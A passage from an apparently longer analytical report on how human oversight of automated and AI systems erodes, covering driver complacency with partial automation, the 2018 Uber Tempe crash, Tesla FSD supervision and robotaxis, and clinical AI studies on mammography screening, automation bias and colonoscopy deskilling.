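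People depart from procedure all the time, often for good reasons. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by following them exactly. Someone who writes a procedure for one task can't foresee everything else the worker will be doing at the same time. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, notes that people sometimes break rules with good intentions, although violations that become routine may push work past a safety limit.

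*Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) suggests that violations can be a sign of high safety, because they can occur only where there are rules and defenses to violate. A company with no review procedure for its AI model can't violate one, so counting violations alone could make a careful company look worse than a careless one.

The objection shows that not every departure is a failure. Some of the stages above could even be improvements, since people in the fact-checking experiment described earlier added most when they handled only the cases in which the AI was unsure. But the objection doesn't show that unexamined departures are safe. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. His argument supports an adaptation only if people know where the boundary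 is. The helicopters' exception was sensible for their crews, but its safety depended on the fighter pilots knowing about it.

### Signs to measure before an accident

Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, argues that organizations under constant pressure to optimize need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. For an AI deployment, useful ones might include:

- **Completed checks.** The share of required reviews that people actually carried out, taken from system logs rather than from the written procedure.
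- **Exceptions.** How many are in force, how old they are, and whether the people who depend on the original rule know about them.
- **Loosened thresholds.** How often someone relaxed a rule soon after it raised an alarm.
- **Lucky escapes.** Errors that caused no harm only by chance, which the log should keep separate from errors that a check stopped.
- **Late discoveries.** The number of errors that customers report for each one that reviewers catch.

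Comparing customer complaints with the number of errors caught can help distinguish a better model from weaker checking. Suppose customers complain about 5% of the errors that reviewers miss. Full review catches 160 errors a month and leads to two complaints, or one for every 80 errors caught. Spot checks catch 40 and lead to eight complaints, or one for every five. If the model had become four times as accurate and reviewers still caught 80% of its errors, the ratio would have stayed at one to 80. But complaints can arrive late, and some errors never produce any, so a fall in complaints doesn't prove that checking still works.

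Hospital researchers have measured skipped procedures without waiting for an accident. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey that asked staff at two highly regarded children's hospitals how often they skipped steps when giving medication. The hospitals had similar levels of violations. Staff reported more violations in emergencies than in routine work, and more when checking a patient's identity than when recording the dose. Such results can show where a procedure doesn't fit the work. But people may underreport what they skip, and a high count doesn't show that patients were harmed, so an organization would need to compare the skipped checks with the errors that got through.

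## Driver assistance and automated-driving test fleets

Researchers have filmed drivers for weeks as they got used to cars that partly drive themselves, whereas few companies record how carefully their staff check an AI model. *Partial automation* keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed and following distance, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when it fails. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Adaptive cruise control* handles only speed and following distance, and it also relies on the driver for oversight.

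### Four weeks with a car that steers

*Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty volunteers drove either a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. At first, automation made little difference to how often drivers showed signs of disengagement, which were handling electronics or having both hands off the wheel. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show these signs as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

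Only ten of the volunteers drove the Volvo. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed those ten as group A in *Rinse and repeat* and added two groups, for 29 drivers in all. Analysts coded about 139 hours of highway video for phone use, eating, grooming and other tasks that occupy the eyes and hands.

| Share of driving time | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting tasks, manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
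| Distracting tasks, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracting tasks, manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Distracting tasks, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Both hands off, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Both hands off, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Drivers in Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction later more than tripled. Group A's drivers took their hands off the wheel and handled their phones more. Group B's drivers used electronics less, but the share of time they spent on tasks like eating and grooming rose from 1% to 24%. A steering-wheel sensor would not have detected this, because they kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time.

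These figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes, so group B's 24.7% is only about nine minutes. One or two drivers' habits could account for much of the change.

Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which gives a rough test of whether a better system makes people less careful. The first update made the steering cut out less often, yet group B, which drove with it, started out nearly as attentive as group A. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent, and group C, which drove after it, was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. But the researchers had also changed the training, stressing the system's limits to groups A and B and its benefits to group C. Group C then used the system for 26 hours, compared with about three hours in each of the other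 groups. The emphasis on benefits may therefore explain more of group C's distraction than the software does.

Drivers also learn what a monitoring system measures. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports on a separate IIHS study, in which 14 people drove more than 19,300 km with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km. The drivers responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. The president of IIHS says in CDOT's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do".

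The way a system shares steering with the driver may also affect driver engagement. Some systems switch off automated steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel. Drivers used to these systems were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

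### Speeding, crashes and emergency braking

Some drivers also use automation to go faster. In a 2021 IIHS study of 40 Boston-area drivers, people were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit on highways when they used adaptive cruise control or partial automation than when they drove manually. But Reagan and colleagues point out that other field research links adaptive cruise control to longer following distances and gentler braking. Faster driving might cancel some of that benefit, but measuring how much requires crash data.

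In 2024, IIHS and its sister organization, which analyzes insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW models and found little evidence that adding partial automation to the cars' other safety systems prevents more crashes. Driver inattention may have offset a real benefit, or partial automation may have had little benefit in the first place, which is also a possible explanation for Peltzman's data on highway deaths.

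Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted, has a much better record. IIHS found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them. A partnership of carmakers and NHTSA later estimated that automatic braking prevented 46% of such crashes in cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% in those from 2021–2023. The benefit grew as the technology improved, with no sign that drivers offset it by taking less care.

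The likely reason is that emergency braking leaves the driver's job unchanged. Drivers rarely feel it work, and relying on it would mean repeated violent stops, so they gain little by paying less attention. Partial automation works on every trip and makes it easier to look at a phone. Similar software can either drive under human supervision or back up a human driver. In September 2026, Tesla added a backup feature that lets its self-driving software avoid a collision by taking over from a person who is driving manually (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*).

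### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. One employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

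The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would enter the car's path.

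The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to rely on the operator to intervene, but it gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

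The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

On an earlier lap, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile route about 50,000 times, apparently without hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of thumb for clean runs given earlier, that record is still consistent with hitting one about every 190,000 miles. For comparison, US drivers travel roughly 90 million miles for each road death.

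Uber had weakened several safeguards before the crash:

- **Emergency braking.** The Volvo came with its own system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. In simulations by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, this system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
- **The second operator.** Until the fall of 2017, one employee watched the road while another noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, as Fortune (2019) reported.
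- **Monitoring of operators.** A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It found that Uber's self-driving group had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, and it attributed all three failings to the group's inadequate safety culture. The group had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross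 there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Removing the second operator affected both the share of errors caught and the number of miles driven. If, for example, the person at the wheel misses 20% of the software's dangerous errors and a colleague would catch half of those, removing the colleague doubles the number of errors that go uncaught per mile. If the company then uses the freed staff to drive twice as many miles, four times as many errors go uncaught in total.

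### Trust, cost and convenience at Uber

Did Uber cut its safeguards because it trusted the software? The reasons on record mostly point elsewhere.

| Decision | Reason on record | Role of trust in the software |
|---|---|---|
| One operator instead of two | Simpler note-taking, and more cars on the road | None stated |
| Volvo's emergency braking off | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | None stated |
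| One-second delay before braking | Fear of false alarms | Uber distrusted the software |
| Few checks of operators' video | None given | Unknown |
| Operator watching a show | None (she said she had been using the tablet, which its data contradict) | Probably substantial |

Uber moved to one operator mainly to increase capacity. It told investigators that the change allowed more test cars to run, and the NTSB does not report that managers thought the driving had improved enough to need less supervision. The braking decisions arose from technical problems, but cost or schedule may have influenced how long those problems remained unsolved. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which system's brake commands took priority, so that Uber's and Volvo's systems could run together.

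The operator's behavior comes closest to risk compensation. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had also positioned the phone before the drive began, which looks more like a settled habit than a lapse of attention. The vehicle's software was far from reliable, but she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Operators may relax because they see few serious failures, whatever the true error rate.

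The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that better software leads managers to cut oversight. It is stronger evidence that a company can cut oversight for other reasons while its software is still poor, and that each safeguard can depend on another that has already weakened. The software left braking to the operator, who seems to have relied on the software, and nobody was checking the operator.

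When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph. The NTSB said these changes only began to address the problems.

### Google's decision to remove the supervisor

Several years earlier, Google had seen drivers stop paying attention. In 2012 it lent employees outside its self-driving team cars that could drive themselves on highways. The employees agreed to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. Google later reported that one employee had searched the back seat for a laptop at 65 mph. In 2017 the head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said that others had napped or put on makeup. After the trial, Google gave up on a car that needs a driver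 to take over and worked on one that needs no driver.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) lists six solutions, the first of which is to avoid making the driver a supervisor. Fewer than about 5% of the studies it surveyed recommended this, and most recommended helping the supervisor instead. Removing the supervisor, as Google chose to do, is expensive because the software has to be safe on its own before the company can sell it, whereas partial automation can earn money while the driver still catches its mistakes.

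Carmakers that kept the driver in charge differed greatly in how they checked that the driver was paying attention. In Cabrall and colleagues' review of systems from around 2017, only Cadillac monitored the driver with a camera, and Infiniti's system appeared not to react to inattention. Tesla had the most stages of warning, but it did not withdraw automated steering until about 30 seconds after the first. A car at 65 mph travels over half a mile in that time, and an attentive driver in Tempe would have had at most four seconds to react.

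### Tesla's drivers

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can change lanes and make turns but still requires an attentive driver. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on attention. As FSD improved, Tesla made supervision less intrusive, replacing most reminders to touch the wheel with a cabin camera from 2024. TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows* reports that in November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders the company would look at the safety statistics within a month or two and then "allow you to text and drive".

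This is an unusually explicit plan to let drivers be less attentive because the system has become safer. In December, when an owner asked whether the latest version of FSD already allowed extended phone use, Musk answered that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel was still illegal in 49 states, and the driver was still liable, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). Tesla also kept some checks and could suspend a driver's access to FSD after five attention violations.

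If an attentive driver corrects 99% of the software's dangerous errors and a texting driver corrects 80%, the texting driver misses 20 times as many. The software's rate of dangerous errors would therefore have to fall twentyfold to keep the risk the same. These catch rates are invented, and Tesla would need real ones to justify allowing drivers to text. Safety statistics from attentive drivers measure the car and driver together, so they don't show how safe the car would be with a driver who isn't watching the road.

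Some drivers have stopped watching the road. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives. NBC News identified 43 videos of drivers asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article that relays a Reuters report. The videos show that drivers can get past the monitoring, but not how common this is, because nobody knows how many trips the videos come from. They also can't show whether it became more common as the software improved.

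Better software can also attract people who are less able to supervise it. In July 2026 Tesla advertised FSD with a video of a 93-year-old driver (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). A lawyer quoted in that article argues that the older people who would gain most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it, because of slow reactions or poor sight. *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk also promoted a video of a 98-year-old who admits to not watching the road. If the mix of drivers shifts towards people like these, the average catch rate can fall even though no individual has become less careful. The same drivers might be more dangerous without FSD, so a fair comparison would include the crashes it prevents.

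### Regulators and courts

US regulators have mostly responded to particular failures. California accused Tesla of misleading customers about what its software could do, and the company then added "Supervised" to the software's name. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. The agency is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. In March 2026 it stepped up another investigation, of about 3.2 million cars, over whether FSD detects hazards and warns drivers in time when visibility is poor.

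Some of the pressure on Tesla concerns how much drivers trust its systems. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA to assess whether Tesla's driver monitoring still works when the cabin camera is covered or the driver wears sunglasses. Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving (FSD) by then (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). In October Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). A more modest name could lower drivers' expectations, but someone who has seen the car handle hundreds of trips may give that experience more weight than the name.

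### Robotaxis without a person in the car

Robotaxi companies remove the onboard monitor once they judge the software ready. Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025 with a monitor in each car and began some rides without one in January 2026. Its Austin fleet had been in 14 crashes over 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, which Osmonbekov puts at about eight times the average rate for US drivers. The comparison may be unfair, because robotaxi operators have to report minor crashes that ordinary drivers often don't. Still, this record would be a poor reason to remove the monitors, so Tesla's decision probably reflected confidence in newer software or commercial pressure more than a demonstrated safety advantage.

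Other staff assist the cars remotely. In 2023 Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These ratios are weak evidence of the catch rate, because the assistants mostly respond to requests from the cars instead of watching each one. They can't correct a mistake that the car hasn't detected unless someone else reports it.

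A ratio of remote assistants to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The company said that delays in answering them added to the congestion. Better software allows fewer assistants per car, but there must be enough to handle problems that affect many cars at once as well as the average rate of requests.

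### Ratings that depend on the driver

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, designed a grade for assisted driving that gives carmakers a reason to keep the driver involved. In the version it introduced in 2020, a car could earn up to 100 points each for vehicle assistance, driver engagement and safety backup. Engagement covers how the carmaker describes the system, how it monitors the driver and whether it lets the driver share the steering. The total is

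min(assistance, engagement) + safety backup

A car therefore gets no credit for assistance beyond its engagement score. Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for safety backup, so its total was 36 + 95 = 131, a "moderate" grade. An engagement score of 87 would have raised the total to 182 and earned the top grade.

The formula scores vehicle assistance and driver engagement as complements, because more assistance can make further engagement worth more points. This scoring rule doesn't show that the two also complement each other in preventing crashes. But it removes the reward for manufacturers that sell a more capable system and do nothing to keep the driver attentive.

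IIHS rates only the safeguards, not how well the car drives. It considers whether a system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly it issues warnings, what it does if the driver doesn't respond, and whether it works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking turned off. Of the first 14 systems it rated, in March 2024, none was rated good, one Lexus system was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. Both of Tesla's systems were rated poor, but they were tested with software that predated the changes from the 2023 recall.

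## Clinical AI: fewer readers, missed errors and lost skill

The best evidence that an organization can safely cut human checks comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although breast radiologists are scarce in many countries. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

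### The MASAI trial

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI-supported reading in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. An AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were instructed to turn on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only after reading the images themselves. A person still read every mammogram, unlike in the fact-checking policy described earlier, which left confident cases to the AI alone.

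| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They also often overruled the AI. For the riskiest 1% or so of mammograms, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false, yet they called back only 39% of these women.

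*Interval cancers* are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Some were not yet visible at the screening, so not all of them are mistakes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

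The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

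The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11, which suggests most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Some may never have needed treatment, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

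MASAI is evidence of planned substitution. The program chose beforehand which readings to drop, kept a control group, and counted errors through a cancer registry, which doesn't depend on radiologists noticing their own mistakes. But the trial added AI and removed most second readings at the same time. No group had both AI and two readers, so the trial can't show how much of the AI's benefit the program gave up by cutting readings. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite suggests that the program gave up little. In that study, double reading found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a gain similar to MASAI's for women of the same age. However, the study was not randomized and compared its results with those of earlier patients.

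The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of years of routine use. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they read without AI in about half their sessions. Nearly all were experienced, and they knew that researchers would compare the two methods. A hospital that adopts the AI method permanently will have no unaided sessions to keep its readers in practice and no control group for detecting a decline.

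The trial showed no sign of growing complacency. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these results from the trial's totals gives about 7.2 and 4.5 for the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more. The widening gap could also be due to chance.

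### Radiologists given wrong advice

MASAI measured the combined result of right and wrong AI advice. Researchers have also planted errors in the advice to see what radiologists do when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

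| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of the AI's errors that radiologists caught. Even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of them. All three groups also rejected correct advice about a fifth of the time, as the other accuracy column shows. Over the 40 mammograms, the average inexperienced radiologist corrected 2.4 of the AI's 12 errors but introduced 5.7 new ones, so the AI alone would have been more accurate. The average very experienced radiologist corrected 5.5 and introduced 5.0, barely improving on the AI.

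Radiologists also took less time per mammogram as the session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal in which the study appeared. They may have been relying more on the AI, but people also speed up as they get used to new software.

Everyone in the experiment had the AI's suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms these radiologists would have misjudged anyway. A later study in the same journal compared reading with and without AI. It used 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' detection rate for the cancers the AI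 missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and that they examined the images less closely when they had AI. They missed about twice as many of these cancers with AI as without it.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than would occur in a screening program. When errors are rarer, radiologists could catch an even smaller share of them, because people tend to miss rare targets more often (the low-prevalence effect). But radiologists might also take more care with real patients than with a test set.

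A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested ordinary AI support instead of planted errors. With AI, the average time two radiologists took to read a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. They found 7% fewer of the cancers but correctly cleared 28% more of the healthy women, which looks like the shift to a stricter criterion described earlier. The experiment also shows that AI support doesn't always raise cancer detection as it did in MASAI, although the test set contained many more cancers than normal screening.

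### A heart-sound AI that stops working

Human oversight is also supposed to protect patients when a reliable AI gets worse, for example because of a software fault or a change in the patient population. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a decline with 48 participants. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

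Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, a further clue that something was wrong.

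Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, making about 1.9 mistakes in ten recordings compared with the AI's one. In the last block, all the AI's advice was wrong, and participants' accuracy fell to 58%. They followed the wrong advice the other 42% of the time.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

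The trial also tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Half of the participants classified each sound first and could then revise their answer. This did not improve their performance overall. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that forming a view first protects people from bad advice.

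The cognitive-forcing group's first answers help explain the failure. Their accuracy stayed about the same throughout the experiment, and from the second block on, they were more accurate than the group's final answers. So participants could often hear the difference, but gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. They lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

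A separate experiment with radiologists found almost the same thing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and switched to it in 33.9% when they had already decided. Advice that came with an explanation misled them less often in both conditions.

Schlicker and colleagues had the AI decline over only 40 recordings, always in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. A real fault might be subtler, and a doctor would usually have other evidence. But the result suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on doctors to report a failing AI. Doctors don't know the right answers, so they see only that the AI disagrees with them more often, and they may blame themselves.

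A small audit could do much better. Suppose a hospital regularly tests its AI on 20 recordings with known diagnoses and investigates if the AI gets five or more wrong. If the AI is still 90% accurate, the test raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the test detects the problem about 95% of the time.

### Do doctors edit AI-written notes less over time?

Many doctors now use *ambient AI*, which drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit for the doctor to correct and sign. If doctors become complacent, they might correct less over time. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites earlier work showing that clinicians often edit the drafts, and that how much they edit varies by section of the note, specialty and person. But that work doesn't show how an individual doctor's editing changes with experience.

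According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, earlier evaluations relied largely on surveys, interviews, or scores for how closely an AI-written note matched a reference text. Few compared real drafts with the notes that doctors signed, so it is still unclear whether doctors edit less over time and whether more errors then get through.

Doctors might also edit less for reasons other than complacency. The drafts might have improved, or doctors might have learned to say their findings aloud so that the AI includes them. The mix of users could also have changed, and some specialties edit much more than others. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings and count the remaining errors. That is possible only while the recordings exist, and clinics have yet to settle the legal question of how long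 to keep data.

Some errors in notes may be particularly easy to miss. Clinicians complain that some sections are too long and others leave out detail. A long section takes more effort to check, and a doctor can spot a missing symptom only by remembering that the patient mentioned it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

An AI can also affect how well people work without it. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills when they only monitor, and the first field data on this in medicine come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

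Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

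The study was observational, and several things besides AI could explain the drop:

- **Different patients.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways.
- **More work.** The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been hurrying. The researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.
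- **Regression to the mean.** The two centers with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest drops, as would happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

There was also no such decline in the most serious findings. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, and doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

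Even if AI did cause the drop, *deskilling* may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with decades of practice seem unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may have become used to the AI's marks and looked less actively when it was off. If so, their attention could return soon after a hospital stops using the AI, whereas lost skill would take retraining.

A follow-up from Norway supports this more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the table aren't directly comparable between the two countries.

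| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, the results rule out a drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not one of up to about five percentage points. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They also had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

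The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI arrived. Those doctors also had years to improve, so the study can't rule out a smaller loss. The evidence for lasting deskilling is weak, and the evidence for a temporary drop comes mainly from one study with serious confounding.

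If working with AI makes doctors less attentive when they work without it, a trial that uses the same doctors in both groups will exaggerate the AI's benefit. After the AI arrived in the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of about 3 percentage points. But the rate before the AI arrived was 28.4%, about 3 points higher than the later rate with AI, though that difference could be chance.

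The same doubt applies to MASAI, where one set of radiologists read for both groups. If alternating with AI made them worse at double reading, the trial compared the new method with a weakened version of the old one. The detection rate in the control group fell from 5.1 per 1,000 to about 4.5 among the last quarter of women, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The radiologists' results from before the trial would be a better baseline.

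### What separates the good result from the bad ones

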